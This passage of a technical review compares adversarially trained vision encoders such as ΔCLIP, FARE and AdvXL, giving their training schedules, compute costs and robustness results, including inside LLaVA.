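The main results for the larger encoders include image attacks only on ImageNet, which FARE used for training, so they provide little evidence about zero-shot robustness. Abad Rocamora and colleagues lacked the compute to train the even larger ViT-bigG vision encoder.

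### How ΔCLIP trains

ΔCLIP is the robust encoder behind Δ²LLaVA. Wang and colleagues trained it from scratch on DataComp-1B, a public set of about 1.3 billion image-text pairs from the web. Half of the captions were the original web text, and a model wrote the other half.

ΔCLIP first trains the text encoder on clean data and then freezes it. It then trains the vision encoder, a ViT-H/14, on attacked images with CLIP's contrastive loss, as AdvFLYP later did in fine-tuning. ΔCLIP also adds a loss from a model called CoCa that rewards the model for writing the image's caption, because early experiments suggested that this improves both clean accuracy and robustness.

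Most of the training used small images and weak attacks:

| Stage | Image size | Attack steps | Radius | Images seen | Share of compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion | 53% |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million | 28% |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million | 19% |

The estimates in the last column count one pass per attack step and one per weight update, with each pass weighted by the number of tokens. A 112 × 112 image has 65 tokens, compared with 257 at 224 × 224 and 577 at 336 × 336. The first stage therefore covers 89% of the images with about half the compute.

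Wang and colleagues report that training ΔCLIP took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod. By the same count, also weighted by parameters, it took about 550 times as much compute as FARE on a ViT-L/14. Since FARE needs about 0.2% of the compute of CLIP's pretraining, ΔCLIP took roughly 1.2 times as much compute as that pretraining. This is far below the five to ten times that adversarial training usually adds, mainly because the images were small. The estimate leaves out the text encoder, the captioning loss and generating the synthetic captions.

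### ΔCLIP and the fine-tuned encoders

Wang and colleagues tested the encoders with the two PGD variants from AutoAttack at 4/255. On ImageNet, ΔCLIP scored 60.0%, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA-4 and 35.4% for FARE-4. Its clean accuracy was 74.8%, almost the same as TeCoA-4's 74.9%, although TeCoA-4 had trained on ImageNet's labels. The gap is wider on most other datasets:

| Test set | CLIP ViT-L/14, clean | FARE-4, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | TeCoA-4, attacked | FARE-4, attacked | ΔCLIP, attacked |
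| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-A | 70.8% | 23.7% | 46.1% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 21.6% |
| ObjectNet | 68.9% | 43.9% | 63.3% | 13.1% | 9.7% | 42.9% |
| Stanford Cars | 77.9% | 63.8% | 91.7% | 8.5% | 12.7% | 88.0% |
| FGVC (aircraft) | 31.6% | 22.0% | 40.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 30.4% |
| EuroSAT | 62.6% | 18.2% | 37.8% | 6.5% | 11.1% | 5.0% |
| Average of nine datasets* | 72.7% | 56.6% | 73.0% | 23.3% | 23.8% | 56.3% |

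*Cars, aircraft, EuroSAT, Caltech101, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, DTD, Flowers and Pets.

On average, ΔCLIP is as accurate on clean images as OpenAI's CLIP and keeps 77% of that accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for FARE-4. The exception is EuroSAT, where ΔCLIP scores 5.0%, below both FARE-4 and random guessing.

OpenAI's CLIP is an imperfect baseline for ΔCLIP's clean accuracy because the two models had different training data. An ordinary OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, trained on LAION-400M, scored 89.6% on cars and 46.5% on ImageNet-A, close to ΔCLIP's scores on both. ΔCLIP's lead over OpenAI's CLIP on cars and its deficit on ImageNet-A may therefore be due more to its web data than to adversarial training.

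Wang and colleagues think TeCoA and FARE overfit to ImageNet because its images are not diverse enough. That is plausible, but a comparison with ΔCLIP can't establish it, because so much else differs:

| | FARE-4 | ΔCLIP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vision encoder | ViT-L/14, 304 million | ViT-H/14, 632 million |
| Starting weights | OpenAI's CLIP | Random |
| Images | ImageNet | DataComp-1B |
| Text | None | Web text and synthetic captions |
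| Loss | Distance to original embedding | Contrastive and captioning |
| Largest image size | 224 × 224 | 336 × 336 |
| Attacked images seen | 2.56 million | 5.76 billion |
| Largest training radius | 4/255 | 8/255 |

Model size is probably not the main cause. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' FARE encoder is also a ViT-H/14, but it scored 48.4% on ImageNet at 2/255, while ΔCLIP scored 60.0% at twice that radius. ΔCLIP should do at least as well at the smaller radius, so the gap there should be about 12 points or more.

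Malik, Naseer and Khan's 2026 tests in LLaVA also support this. The adversarially pretrained AdvXLCLIP-L was far more robust than FARE-4, although both are ViT-L encoders. Differences in data, captions, loss and compute could still explain these results.

### AdvXL: changing size and data separately

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers better evidence on which of these matter. Its method, AdvXL, trains ImageNet classifiers adversarially from scratch in two stages, a schedule similar to the one ΔCLIP later used. The first stage uses small images and one or two attack steps, and the second uses 224 × 224 images and three steps. For web images, which have no class labels, AdvXL uses the contrastive loss with a frozen text encoder.

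The robust column is for PGD-20, and every model finished on ImageNet:

| Encoder | Extra data | Images seen in first stage | Clean | Robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
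| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H adds 0.2 points of robustness with ImageNet alone and 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many images. Larger models seem to need more data to benefit from their size, which may be why FARE's ViT-H/14 was barely more robust than its ViT-L/14 after training on ImageNet.

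More varied data helps even without longer training. Adding ImageNet-21K raised the ViT-L's robust accuracy by 1.4 points with the same number of training images seen, and training longer on it added another 2.2 points. The runs on web data scored highest, but they were also by far the longest.

After a brief third stage at 336 × 336, the ViT-H/14 reached 69.8% under the full AutoAttack at 4/255 and the ViT-g/14 reached 71.0%. The best earlier model had scored 59.6%. Both AdvXL models have 83.9% clean accuracy, so the ViT-g/14's 60% increase in parameters raised robust accuracy by 1.2 points and didn't improve clean accuracy. (The paper's table lists the ViT-H/14 at 304 million parameters, which is the size of a ViT-L.) Using the same counting method as for ΔCLIP, the two runs took about 180 and 290 times as much compute as FARE.

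These scores aren't comparable with ΔCLIP's 60.0%, since AdvXL trained on ImageNet's labels. AdvXL also tested its models under other norms, which the CLIP papers mostly didn't do. Its ViT-g/14, trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, scored 70.4% under ℓ2 attacks of radius 2, about 14 points above the previous best for models trained that way.

The second stage is a kind of adversarial fine-tuning. Twenty epochs of it raised a ViT-B/16's robust accuracy from 39.3% to 52.5%. Using the same compute to lengthen the first stage worked much worse. The first stage used single-step attacks, but the model's 39.3% accuracy under PGD-20 means that catastrophic overfitting had not occurred.

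Since the weights are public, in UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), others can start from a robust encoder without repeating the pretraining.

### AdvXL encoders inside LLaVA

Malik and colleagues did this in *Robust-LLaVA*. They took the ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14 weights and trained LLaVA around each encoder in the ordinary way, without attacks. The table averages the caption scores on COCO and Flickr30k with accuracy on TextVQA, under the staged attack:

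| Encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 85.5 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| FARE-4, ViT-L/14 | 72.9 | 33.5 | 21.1 | 11.4 |
| AdvXL, ViT-H/14 | 64.5 | 51.0 | 41.4 | 24.7 |
| AdvXL, ViT-g/14 | 66.6 | 52.4 | 43.3 | 26.8 |

The AdvXL encoders roughly double FARE-4's score at 4/255 but do worse on clean images. The drop is largest for reading text. On TextVQA, the ViT-g/14 scores 24.3%, compared with 33.4% for FARE-4 and 44.1% for the original CLIP. Adversarial pretraining doesn't have to cause this drop, since LLaVA with ΔCLIP scored 42.7% in Wang and colleagues' test. A likelier cause is that AdvXL's training ends on ImageNet, whose labels don't train an encoder to read text.

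Malik and colleagues credit both the robust encoder and the training of LLaVA around it. They also tested this training with a weaker encoder, a ViT-B/16 trained adversarially on ImageNet alone. Under a single, weaker attack at 4/255, its COCO caption score was 53.5, compared with 61.1 for FARE-4 and 93.2 for the ViT-g/14. On question answering, it scored 32.7%, close to FARE-4's 32.2%, while the ViT-g/14 reached 41.3%. Training LLaVA around a robust encoder therefore does not by itself explain the AdvXL results, although the ViT-B/16 is both smaller than the ViT-g/14 and trained on less data.

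Giving LLaVA a second encoder doesn't safely recover the lost clean accuracy. Adding the original CLIP to the ViT-g/14 raised the clean COCO score from 110.4 to 125.9 but lowered the score at 4/255 from 93.2 to 18.1, because the attacker exploits the weaker encoder. Adding FARE-4 instead gave a score of 64.8 at 4/255, close to that of FARE-4 alone.

The ViT-g/14 is also more robust than FARE-4 to ordinary image damage. As snow went from the mildest to the most severe level, caption scores fell by 50% with FARE-4, 25% with the ViT-g/14 and 14% with the original CLIP. For Gaussian noise, the drops were 56%, 28% and 34%. On POPE, the hallucination test, LLaVA scored 77.7 with FARE-4, 82.9 with the ViT-g/14 and 86.3 with the original CLIP.

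### The missing comparison

None of these papers compares fine-tuning with adversarial pretraining under otherwise equal conditions. Such a test would use one architecture, perhaps a ViT-L/14, with the same web pairs, captions, loss, image sizes and radii. One encoder would start from random weights and the other from ordinary pretraining on the same pairs. Both would train on attacked images and be tested at several compute levels between FARE's and ΔCLIP's.

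How the compute for adversarial fine-tuning compares with that for robust pretraining from scratch would depend on how one counts the ordinary pretraining. Someone who downloads CLIP doesn't have to run that pretraining, so only the adversarial fine-tuning counts. A laboratory training a new model would have to add the two together, and robust pretraining may then not look so compute-intensive.

AdvFLYP is at one end of this range, since it starts from CLIP's weights and trains on web image-text pairs with nearly the same loss as ΔCLIP. Its robust accuracy kept rising as the training data grew from 100,000 pairs to a million. Nobody has tested it with a hundred million pairs or on a ViT-H/14.

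The closest to an equal-size comparison is between two ImageNet classifiers listed in Wang and colleagues' AdvXL paper. Both are versions of ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network with 198 million parameters. One started from ordinary pretrained weights and trained on 128 million attacked images, while the other started from scratch and trained on 384 million. They scored 57.7% and 58.5% under AutoAttack at 4/255, so starting from pretrained weights reduced adversarial training by about two thirds and accuracy by 0.8 points. The comparison is inexact because different groups trained the two models and the pretrained one had modified input layers. The pretrained model also used 50 times as many attacked images as FARE.
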